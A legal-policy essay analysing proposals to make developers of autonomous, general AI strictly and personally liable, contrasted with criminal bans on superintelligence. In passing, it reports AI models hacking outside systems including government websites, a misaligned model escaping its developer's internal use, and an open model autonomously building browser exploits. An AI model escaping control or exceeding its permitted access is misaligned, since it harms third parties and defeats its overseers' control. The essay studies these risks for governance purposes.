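# Strict and Personal Liability for Developers of General Autonomous AI as a Way to Prevent Dangerous Development

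## The proposal and the legal terms it uses

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. Courts impose it mostly after the harm has happened, but the prospect of paying also changes what people do beforehand. A demolition firm that will have to pay for every neighbouring wall it cracks uses smaller charges or turns the job down. Some advocates of stopping the most dangerous artificial intelligence want to use this effect. A developer, the company that trains an AI model, would have to pay for all the harm its system caused, however careful it had been. Its executives and directors could lose their own money or liberty if their conduct had been bad enough. These risks might lead the company to decide not to build the system.

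The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives the fullest version of the idea in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He argues that governments should prevent the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines by three properties: autonomy (it acts independently), generality (it handles a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (it is very good at them). Here, a "covered system" means one that is high in all three. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The essay presents his own views rather than the institute's official position, though he calls the two compatible.

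The plan combines liability with reporting of the computation used for AI, hard caps on that computation, and tiered safety regulation. Aguirre relies on the caps to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He doubts that they would stop AGI, because a cap is a blunt tool and would have to be quite low to catch every system powerful enough to do serious damage. Liability is meant to deter companies from building the covered systems that stay below the caps.

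As an invented example, suppose a company expects a $10 billion profit from a system that has a one in a hundred chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the public is $20 billion. If the company is careful and is liable only when someone proves it careless, it expects to pay no damages and keep the $10 billion profit. If it must pay regardless of care, it expects to lose $10 billion on the project. Economists say that the second rule *internalises* the risk, moving it onto the party that creates it, and Aguirre uses the same word. This deters the company only if it can pay $2 trillion and believes the one in a hundred estimate, and either condition may fail. If its leaders put the chance at one in ten thousand, they expect to pay only $200 million in damages and will still build the system.

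### The legal terms

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, which requires proof that the defendant took less than reasonable care. If a driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist wins by showing that a reasonable driver would have watched the road and that the lapse caused the injury. If the driver hit the cyclist because of a sudden, unforeseeable heart attack, the claim would normally fail and the cyclist would bear the loss.

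Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Someone who keeps a tiger behind a good lock and a high fence is liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, though the neighbour must still prove that the tiger caused the wound. US law applies the same rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, which remain very risky even when done carefully.

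Under joint and several liability, each party responsible for a harm can be made to pay for all of it. Suppose a house burns down because an electrician wired it badly and a builder covered up the fault. If the electrician has since gone bankrupt, the owner can collect the whole loss from the builder, who may then try to recover the electrician's share. This puts the risk that one wrongdoer can't pay on the other wrongdoer rather than on the victim.

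Limited liability, by contrast, protects a company's owners from its debts, because the company is legally a separate person. If a bakery company poisons the guests at a wedding and owes more than it has, the guests can claim its assets, such as its ovens and van, but not the shareholders' houses. The shareholders lose only what they invested, and the guests go without whatever the company cannot pay. The bakery's directors do not ordinarily owe its debts either, though a guest may be able to sue a manager who knew the cream had spoiled.

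A court can also act against a defendant in several ways. If a factory leaks solvent into a river, a farmer downstream can sue for damages, which are money to compensate for the loss. The state can prosecute, but it must meet a higher standard of proof than the farmer. A conviction brings a fine, paid to the state, or prison for the people responsible. A judge can also grant an injunction, an order to stop the leak, which may come before the solvent harms any cattle.

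AI developers are already subject to this law. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an expert group in England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, examined how private law treats harm from AI and found a range of situations in which businesses or individuals could be liable for harm they did not intend. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals might be liable for failing to use reasonable skill and care, and strict liability might apply in some cases, for example under the rules on defective products. Aguirre starts from a similar premise, that developers already face some liability, and wants to change it from fault-based to strict for one class of system.

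### What Aguirre proposes

Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* sets out the provisions, and the appendixes, which begin with his *Compute accounting technical details*, give the legal detail. He wants a statute to classify creating and operating a covered system as an abnormally dangerous activity. Without one, courts would have to decide this case by case after an accident, with the developer's lawyers arguing that software is not comparable to dynamite. His precedent is the transport of hazardous goods, where regulation and court decisions have established strict liability for materials such as explosives, petrol, infectious agents and radioactive waste. Because the classification covers creation as well as operation, a developer would be liable for harm a system caused while still in training.

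Civil liability follows from the classification. It is strict, joint and several, and it covers any harm caused by the model or by its outputs and actions. The wording does not limit it to catastrophes, so a developer would be strictly liable whether a covered system wiped a small firm's accounts or shut down a power grid.

Aguirre's proposal covers the companies that create, provide or host a model, but not end users. Suppose one company trains a covered system, another runs it on its servers, and a customer gives it a task that goes badly wrong. The victim could recover the whole loss from either company, and the two would then settle their shares between them. The customer would face only the ordinary law. Aguirre justifies this by pointing to the long chain of firms behind an AI product. The rule would also give a cloud company with a great deal to lose a reason to turn away developers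 it did not trust, which he would presumably welcome. The position of businesses in the middle is less clear. A bank that builds a trading service on another company's covered system is an operator because it puts the system to use, which points towards strict liability, but it neither made the model nor hosts it.

Under the plan in the appendix, executives and board members would be personally liable, as distinct from the company, only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, such as driving past a school at double the speed limit as the children come out. Wilful misconduct is knowingly doing wrong. Both are kinds of fault, so personal liability in this plan is not strict. If a board had tested its system thoroughly and taken every warning seriously, but a disaster still happened, only the company would have to pay. The chapter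 is less clear on this point. Aguirre describes the highest levels of liability there as "strict and in some cases personal criminal", which could suggest that a chief executive would be liable for any harm at all.

Leaders are at personal risk only where somebody can prove serious fault. This is in tension with Aguirre's expectation that companies will hold back from AGI because "their own leadership are the parties at risk", since his main reason for wanting strict liability is that fault is difficult to prove. A reasonable answer, which he does not spell out, is that in an AI accident it is hard to trace why the model acted as it did and whose engineering was to blame. Whether a director read a report that warned of danger and approved the launch anyway is a much more familiar question, and it can often be answered from emails and minutes.

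Aguirre also proposes criminal penalties for the most egregious cases. He does not define the offence, suggest a sentence, or say whether someone must have been harmed before a prosecution could begin.

A developer can get out of strict liability through a safe harbour, a condition that, when met, returns it to ordinary fault-based liability. The appendix lists five:

- The system is small. It takes less computation than a threshold set at least ten times below the essay's caps. The caps start at 10^27 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) for training and 10^20 per second for running, so the threshold could be no higher than 10^26 and 10^19.
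- The system is weak, which means roughly below human expert level at the tasks for which its makers intend it.
- The system is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- The system is passive. Even after modest modification it has very little ability to act, or to carry out complex tasks of many steps, without direct human involvement.
- The system comes with a guarantee of safety, security and controllability, either from a proof or from a risk analysis that puts the expected harm at a negligible level.

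To claim one of these, the developer prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system's risk is below a stated level. A government agency, or an auditor accredited by one, must then approve it. To show that a system is small, the developer needs only credible estimates of its computation.

Much of the plan's influence on what companies build comes from the list of exemptions. The easiest way for a company to avoid strict liability is to leave out one of the three dangerous properties. Aguirre describes what it could still sell: a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, a self-driving car (which would remain under its existing regulation), or a highly capable general system that takes no action of its own. A large system with all three properties would need the guarantee, which is hard to provide. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that formal proof of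 a property such as "a human can shut it down" was possible for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped that AI-driven proof software would extend it to much more complex ones. The exemption for small systems is more worrying because, as worded, it applies regardless of what the system can do. Aguirre expects better algorithms to get more capability out of less computation, so he thinks the caps may need to be lowered over time. If they are, the threshold for this exemption would have to be lowered too.

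The last provision is for injunctions. Legislation would specify when a judge could halt the training or running of a system that endangers the public. Aguirre offers this as a backstop in case high liability alone does not deter a company, and he reserves it for activities "clearly in the danger zone". He does not say who could apply for an injunction. This is the only part of the liability framework that could stop a determined developer before any harm occurred, because the other parts change the developer's incentives but leave the decision to the developer.

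### Liability first, regulation later

Aguirre argues for starting with liability largely because it could be put in place sooner than regulation. Strong regulation needs political conviction and attracts opposition from industry. He notes that most AI companies publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that he considers quite light. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to get from proposal to effect, and AI may move faster than that. He argues that a liability statute could be quicker because developers are already liable for the damage they cause, and legislators can raise the level of liability for the riskiest systems without first writing detailed technical standards. Companies, campaign groups and agencies could work out the standards afterwards.

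Regulation would then take over in stages. In the finished scheme, the developer of a covered system would need a national authority's approval of its safety and security plan before training, and a safety case before deployment. Compliance with these rules would become the safe harbour, so a developer that followed them would return to fault-based liability, even for a fully covered system. The exemptions for weak, narrow and passive systems would become lighter tiers of regulation.

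In the first stage, there might be nobody to approve safety cases. Aguirre gives that task to an agency or to auditors that an agency has credentialed, and neither might exist when the statute takes effect. Until one does, the developer of a large but harmless system could not secure its safe harbour in advance and would have to argue for it in court once sued. Aguirre seems to anticipate this, since he wants guidance on how courts should treat developers that have not claimed a safe harbour beforehand. Even so, a legislature that wanted the regime to work from the start would probably also have to set up at least a small body to approve safety cases.

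Aguirre gives practical reasons why ordinary negligence is not enough. Fault is hard to trace and assign when systems are complex, nobody fully understands how they work, and many parties may have helped make them. Lawsuits take years. They are also likely to end in fines too small to matter to companies of this size, which is why he thinks the personal liability of executives is important as well.

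The point about tracing fault is the strongest of these. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether the developer was careful enough, so expert witnesses don't have to dispute what counts as reasonable care in training a model. Under joint and several liability, the victim doesn't have to work out each company's share. The victim must still prove that the system caused the harm. The point about delay is weaker. A strict liability claim should be somewhat quicker than a negligence claim because there is less to argue over, but a company facing an enormous award will appeal, and a gross negligence case against a named director may well take longer than the case against the company. Aguirre's wording on the size of awards is loose. Damages in a civil suit are based on the victim's loss, so they would hardly be small after a large disaster. His complaint applies better to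 regulatory penalties and modest settlements than to the catastrophes that most concern him.

Another reason for Aguirre's scheme is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows far more about the system than any victim could. In a negligence case the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas under this scheme the developer must show that its system is safe enough to escape strict liability. A company that expects to make that case has a reason to test, keep records and disclose what it finds.

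Aguirre considers liability insufficient on its own. Arguing for regulation, he writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public". He compares AI with aviation and medicines, industries that he says could not have succeeded without agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, imperfect as those agencies are. He says the "likely (and hopefully!)" result of very high liability is that companies will not develop full AGI until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. This is a prediction about how boards behave, and the chapter does not estimate how large the effect would be. Liability in this plan is a stopgap that would remain useful once a regulator exists, and one should judge it mainly by whether it would hold companies back before then.

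### Prohibition as the alternative

Other campaigners would go straight to a ban. *A Narrow Path*, published by the non-profit ControlAI in 2024, aims to keep anybody from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environment, require models to stay bounded and predictable, and require a licence for models above a certain size. National regulators could shut down training runs, permanently revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Aguirre says he would endorse this plan as well, but thinks it needs even more political will and international coordination than his own.

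Aguirre's plan and ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief for national governments, both use safety cases, but they initially differ on what happens when a developer cannot produce one. While Aguirre's plan still relies on liability, the developer of a covered system may proceed without a safety case unless a judge orders a halt, but is strictly liable. Once his tiered regulation is in force, a system without a safety case could not be released. ControlAI's proposal would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying an AI system without a safety case for the dangerous capabilities in question. A regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its systems and "criminally pursue" it.

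ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* first, then briefs for particular countries, and has since drafted bills for the UK and the US, as it describes in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the UK bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026. It is a private member's bill, a type that seldom passes without government backing. Sponsors often use such bills to raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). In the US, Sanders and Casar have proposed a similar measure, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligent AI.

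ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a draft ban that would make it a crime to work intentionally towards a superintelligent system, or to act with reckless disregard to the risk of developing one. The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continues. On conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of the model and, with narrow exceptions, its destruction. Anyone even partly responsible for a company's offence counts as having committed it too. Their only defence is to show that they did not intend to take part in the forbidden activity, had no reasonable way of knowing about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Directors are much less exposed to liability under Aguirre's proposal, because someone else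 must prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct against them. The bill also lets a minister order a company to suspend an activity, whereas Aguirre would have a judge decide. The bill gives people injured by an AI system no right to compensation.

The two also take effect at different times. The crime in ControlAI's bill is complete when somebody does the forbidden work, even if the system never hurts anyone. Aguirre's civil liability begins with a harm, and until then it is only a threat. The strength of that threat depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. In the invented example of the $2 trillion accident, leaders who put the odds at one in ten thousand went ahead. This matters because the people who run an AI company are likely to be among those most confident that their system is safe. A ban applies whatever they estimate, and it also threatens them with a penalty that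 the company cannot pay for them.

Liability has some advantages over a ban. A ban needs a definition precise enough to support a criminal conviction. The definition in ControlAI's draft depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security by subverting or disabling the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. That is hard to establish about a system that does not exist yet, which may be why the draft also relies on warning signs such as growing skill at hacking or manipulating people. A liability rule can work with a vaguer definition more easily, because a developer unsure whether its system is covered has a reason to avoid building anything close to it. Liability also allows a developer to proceed if it has learned to control its system. Anyone who thinks no developer will learn this in time will see little value in that and will prefer the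 ban.

Many campaigners now ask for both a prohibition and liability. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is a statement of 33 principles, by the Future of Life Institute's count, with more than 900 individual signatories, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They also want those who develop or deploy AI to be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do and for inadequate safety controls, with time limits for suing that allow for harms that emerge slowly.

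*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* proposes weaker civil liability than Aguirre does. It does not mention strict liability or joint and several liability, and a claim about "inadequate" controls sounds much like a negligence claim, with the same argument over how much care was enough. Its wording on criminal liability is broader than his. It calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children, and does not mention gross negligence or wilful misconduct. However, the principle is only one sentence long, so it does not show what a statute would require. The campaign also publishes a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 72% said that AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. A voter could agree with that while thinking only of ordinary negligence law.

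## Deciding which AI systems are covered

The liability rule applies to AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, so applying it requires deciding what "highly" means. Aguirre's liability rules, in Appendix C of his essay, use the three terms without defining them. He leaves the definitions to groups of companies working with campaign groups and government agencies. Until they write them, the best guide to his meaning is Appendix D, which gives definitions he wrote for the later regulatory tiers.

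### The three-part test

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight, or if it could easily be made to do so. Aguirre's examples are self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and programs that sort images do not qualify.

A system has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, succeeds at tasks its makers did not specifically train it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 and MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, meet this definition. Self-driving cars, image generators and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, do not.

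A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024, have strong intelligence, but GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

A month before Aguirre's essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) set out almost the same test. The main difference is that the institute's definition of autonomy has no clause about systems that somebody could easily make autonomous. A chatbot becomes an agent once a programmer connects it to tools and lets it run in a loop, so without such a clause a developer could sell the bare model, leave customers to add the loop, and say that it had never built anything autonomous.

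Some of the examples are odd. MuZero is classed as general because it learned Go, chess and dozens of Atari games, but DeepMind trained it separately for each one, and most people wouldn't call that general. In court, a developer's lawyer could press an expert witness to explain why MuZero is general and an image generator is not.

A system could also meet all three tests and still fall well short of full AGI. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, whereas the test for strong intelligence requires expert performance only across a broad range of tasks. He calls systems between these two levels "expert-competitive", and in March 2025 he thought that o3, given suitable tools, might already be one in mathematics, programming and some sciences.

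### Four systems classified

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Meets all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | No |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Arguable | No |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Yes |

Aguirre's lists determine nearly every entry in the first three rows. He does not rate the intelligence of self-driving cars, and it is debatable whether they match an expert driver, but they do not meet the generality criterion either way.

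Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, too late for Aguirre's lists. It is clearly general, since it can do everything that qualified GPT-4 as general. On intelligence, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The index compares models with each other rather than with people, but Aguirre counts o3 as strong, and the record score puts Fable 5.2 ahead of o3.

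Anthropic's lawyers would probably contest autonomy most strongly. They could argue that customers supervise the model and approve what it does. But the test is what a system can do without supervision, and much weaker models can already do a good deal on their own. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Working alone, it built attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It would be hard to persuade a court that Anthropic's best model cannot complete a task with many steps. The same reasoning would put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the same row of the table.

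### Claiming a safe harbour

A developer can still escape strict liability if an agency or accredited auditor approves its safety case for one of the five safe harbours. Three of these, for weak, narrow and passive systems, are roughly the reverse of the three-part test for autonomy, generality and intelligence. If the victim must first prove that a system meets that test, a narrow system was never covered and its developer needs no safe harbour. These exemptions matter only if the law presumes that a system is covered until its developer shows otherwise. Aguirre seems to intend this, because he wants developers to carry the burden of showing that powerful models are safe enough. A statute would have to state the presumption and define which systems it applies to, since it could hardly apply to all software.

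The statute would also need a rule for developers that file nothing, since Aguirre leaves this to future standards. If failing to file forfeits the safe harbour, the maker of a large but harmless protein model could be strictly liable because it missed a form. If developers can still claim the safe harbour at trial, many will save the cost of a safety case and hire experts only after an accident. A legislature could compromise by allowing late claims but requiring stronger proof.

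**Small systems.** The threshold for this safe harbour can be no higher than 10^26 operations for training and 10^19 operations per second for running, a tenth of Aguirre's caps. His accounting rules, in Appendix A, close a loophole by requiring a developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one to count the computation that went into both.

Outsiders would struggle to check the developer's figures for the computation used in training. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), developers often keep the exact amount secret. For several models, the research group Epoch AI had too little information to estimate the computation directly, so it inferred it from the models' performance. An agency would therefore need access to the developer's own records.

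A worse problem is that very capable systems now fall under the threshold. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation, and it is just as bad for this exemption. Another user replied that Fable could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". If so, Fable 5.2 would be covered while some of Anthropic's other agents would be exempt, however capable they were.

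Computation was already a loose guide to ability. In September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Epoch AI estimated that the largest model to date, xAI's Grok 4, had taken about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Legislators could set the threshold lower, since Aguirre's factor of ten is only a minimum. But a threshold of 10^25 operations would be below the roughly 2 × 10^25 he estimates for GPT-4, and the makers of many unremarkable models would have to file safety cases. Legislators would probably do better to drop this exemption, or to limit it to systems that also fail one of the three tests.

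Appendix C defines a weak system as one roughly below expert level at the tasks "for which it is intended". Appendix D's definition is based on the tasks a system does best. Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent that does the job about as well as a junior clerk but turns out to be an expert hacker. Appendix C would class it as weak even if it were an expert in enough other fields to be strong under Appendix D. Since the developer decides what a product is for, a statute should use the wording in Appendix D.

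A narrow AI system, one with a small, fixed range of tasks, could still be very dangerous. Aguirre's proposed regulations would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. His liability rules make no such exception, so if that system helped someone make a pathogen, its developer would face only fault-based liability.

Few current large language models could count as passive, because the definition covers what a system could do after modest modification. Aguirre admits it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor planners, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

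**Guaranteed systems.** Aguirre treats a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. He does not say how small the expected harm must be to count as negligible. A one-in-a-million chance of a $2 trillion disaster is an expected harm of $2 million, which is trivial for a company of this size, though the public might well object to the risk. The Future of Life Institute is stricter about systems strong in all three properties, and would require a mathematical proof that the system is controllable, including that it will never resist being turned off.

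### Products already on sale

Aguirre designed the regime mainly to stop companies from building full AGI, and his table of AI types gives no current examples of it. But his three-part test sets a lower bar than full AGI, and the best agents on the market now seem to pass it. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and an upper estimate puts the number of agents that could soon exist at nearly two billion. Most of those would run on cheap models, and many might not qualify. Still, a statute passed today would immediately apply to products that already have paying customers.

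This weakens deterrence, because the developer has already paid for training. Suppose a system costs $5 billion to train and will earn $8 billion after running costs, and the developer expects to pay $4 billion in damages. If the statute is in force before training, the developer expects to lose $1 billion and drops the project. If the statute takes effect after training, the developer can't recover the $5 billion, and it expects to be $4 billion better off by selling the system than by withdrawing it. Expected damages above $3 billion would have stopped the project before training, but they must exceed $8 billion for the developer to withdraw the finished system.

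The statute could apply to these products without being retrospective, since Aguirre's classification covers operating a system as well as creating it. Legislators would still face strong pressure to exempt them. An exemption would preserve the effect on future systems, but companies would then argue that each new release was only an update to an exempt one. Legislators could instead raise the threshold to full AGI, which nobody would be selling when the law took effect. The developer of a highly capable agent could then avoid strict liability by pointing to a few kinds of intellectual work that the agent did badly.

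I would keep the lower threshold. It makes the regime more a charge on today's most powerful products than a barrier to a future invention, and it gives developers an incentive to make the next version safer or less autonomous.

### Definitions that turn on outcomes

In the forum post *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (Hernandez, 2025), Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that nobody could show that a system fits this definition until it had caused extinction, when no court would be left to hear the case. She expects companies to exploit the vagueness before then, much as multinationals avoid tax by keeping to the letter of the law while defeating most of its purpose.

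Her model is nuclear arms control, which restricts measurable things that come before a catastrophe. The thresholds include 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. As illustrations of thresholds for AI, she suggests the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. Like Aguirre, she wants strict liability, but she uses the term differently, to mean penalizing a company whose system crosses a threshold even if the system has hurt nobody.

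Aguirre's test avoids her main objection because it depends on what a system can do, which evaluators can examine before any harm occurs. Her point about timing still applies to claims for damages, which nobody can bring until harm has occurred. A court may not consider the definition until after an accident, unless the developer has sought a safe harbour or somebody has asked for an injunction. Her warning about gaming also applies, most obviously to "intended" tasks and "modest" modification.

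Several readers disputed her premise. One said that most proposals he had seen define the target by computation or number of chips, and Hernandez conceded that her claim had been too broad. She was thinking of the language of campaigners, who can reasonably use a slogan as long as they have an answer when a legislator asks for details.

Readers discussed the US ban on assault weapons, a law with a simple name and a detailed text. Hernandez thought its lists of models and features made it usable. Another reader replied that many of those features concerned how a gun looked, so powerful hunting rifles stayed legal and the ban largely failed to reduce gun violence. Aguirre's exemption for small systems has the same weakness, because computation is easy to count but only loosely related to danger.

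One commenter proposed reversing the definition, so that every system counts as AGI unless it is "verifiably incapable", for example because its developer trained it only on protein structures. A critic compared this to calling a glass of tap water a nuclear weapon until someone proves otherwise. Others answered that simple rules could clear the harmless cases, just as a weight limit could rule out anything under a kilogram as a nuclear weapon. But no one knows the equivalent of a critical mass for AI, so this presumption needs safe harbours that are easy to claim.

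A lawyer in Tokyo replied that the line between covered and uncovered systems should be kept vague. In his experience, Japan's tax authority punishes companies that follow the letter of the law but defeat its spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions but does not let them use those answers as loopholes. Companies therefore have a reason to stay well away from the line. He acknowledged that such discretion could lead to corruption and instability, but trusted the authority's professionalism to prevent them. Hernandez doubted that the approach would work in Europe and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects abroad.

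### Whether civil liability can tolerate vagueness

Liability has an advantage over a criminal ban here, because a civil court can behave somewhat like that tax authority. The court looks at one system, with evidence about what that system did, and its ruling guides the next developer. If the court makes a mistake, a company pays money it did not owe. A mistake under a criminal ban could send somebody to prison, which is why criminal law demands clearer definitions.

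Vagueness can still weaken deterrence. The company in the earlier example expects a $10 billion profit from a system with an expected public loss of $20 billion. If the company is careful, it pays only if a court decides that the system is covered. If it puts the chance of that at 40%, it expects to pay $8 billion and goes ahead. The rule deters this company only if it thinks a court is more likely than not to find the system covered. Vagueness may also deter the developer of a harmless system that has little profit at stake.

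Courts can fill gaps in the definition only when cases reach them. Aguirre's rule helps because it covers any harm, so a dispute over an agent that deleted a firm's records could establish what "autonomous" means long before a disaster. However, developers would anticipate this and could settle the cases that threatened to set a precedent against them. The cases that went to judgment would often concern models several years out of date.

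If a court decides that a system is not covered, the victim can still sue for negligence, but that law is also unsettled. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US law, expects that courts will soon have to decide how negligence applies when autonomous agents injure people. It argues that courts should not accept the defense that a developer could not have foreseen a harm because the agent caused it in a novel or obscure way. If courts agree, it will matter less whether a system falls just inside or just outside Aguirre's definition.

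### Measures, auditors and courts

The regime needs measures of autonomy and generality that developers, agencies and courts all accept. Many benchmarks measure ability, but their scores do not show how much supervision a system needs or how many kinds of task it can learn. In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards standard risk tiers for advanced AI. They favoured quantifying risk where possible and using systematic qualitative methods elsewhere. The initiative concluded that a complete standard would need further work.

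It also needs auditors who can test a frontier model and do not depend on its developer for work. Aguirre would require an agency to accredit them but does not say who would pay them. An auditor that developers choose and pay has a reason to find that a system is passive. The agency could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee.

Finally, a court must be able to assess a safety case after an accident. Suppose an auditor approved a model as passive, and a customer then added a few lines of code that turned it into an agent that emptied bank accounts. The victim would argue that the modification was modest and that the auditor was wrong. Aguirre does not say whether the approval would bind the court. If it did, the auditor's mistake would leave the victim having to prove negligence. Otherwise, judges would have to weigh technical evidence about what the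 model could have done, and developers would have less reason to seek approval.

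## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Aguirre's statute would put covered systems into the legal category of abnormally dangerous activities, which began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). In the 1860s John Rylands, who owned a mill in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded the coal mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the courts held him liable because anyone who brings onto his land a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own peril. The House of Lords confirmed the ruling but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

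American courts came to apply a similar rule to blasting and the storage of explosives. For its modern wording they often turn to the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sums up the law that judges have made. A state's courts are free to depart from them. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second)* (1977) gives six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

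- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The judge weighs these factors, and an activity can qualify without meeting every one. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under the older test, a judge could call a fairly common activity abnormally dangerous if the other factors were strong enough, but the newer test excludes any activity in common usage.

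The doctrine also limits which harms count. In a 1954 case from Washington State, a company's blasting frightened a farmer's mink, and the mothers killed their young. The court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening animals is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. A covered system that wiped a small firm's accounts might fall outside the doctrine for the same reason, since people fear such systems because of engineered disease or a ruined power grid. Aguirre wants strict liability for any harm, so his statute would have to remove this limit as well as name the category.

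### How well covered systems fit

The best argument for classing a covered system as abnormally dangerous is that care cannot make it safe. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, cites a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. Weil argues that a developer could follow all of them and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's electricity. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) relies on a similar admission, that the creators of AI do not know what their technology can do.

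This argument is stronger for running a system than for training one. A system in use acts on other people's computers, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI companies have disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites. During training, a developer can keep the system away from outside networks, so harm to strangers requires an escape or a theft. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, notes the first known case of a misaligned model that escaped the frontier company using it internally and caused trouble elsewhere. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai says he thinks losing control of software in a sandbox, an isolated test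 environment, resembles the escape in Rylands' case.

A developer could answer that better care would have prevented the accident. That defence succeeded in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable, largely because ordinary care could have prevented such leaks. The case makes the transport of hazardous goods a weaker precedent than Aguirre suggests. The defence would be awkward for an AI company, though, because blaming its own rushed testing would give the victim grounds for a negligence claim.

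A judge would have to rely on forecasts to assess the size of the harm. Courts that classified blasting as abnormally dangerous had many past accidents to consider, whereas experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

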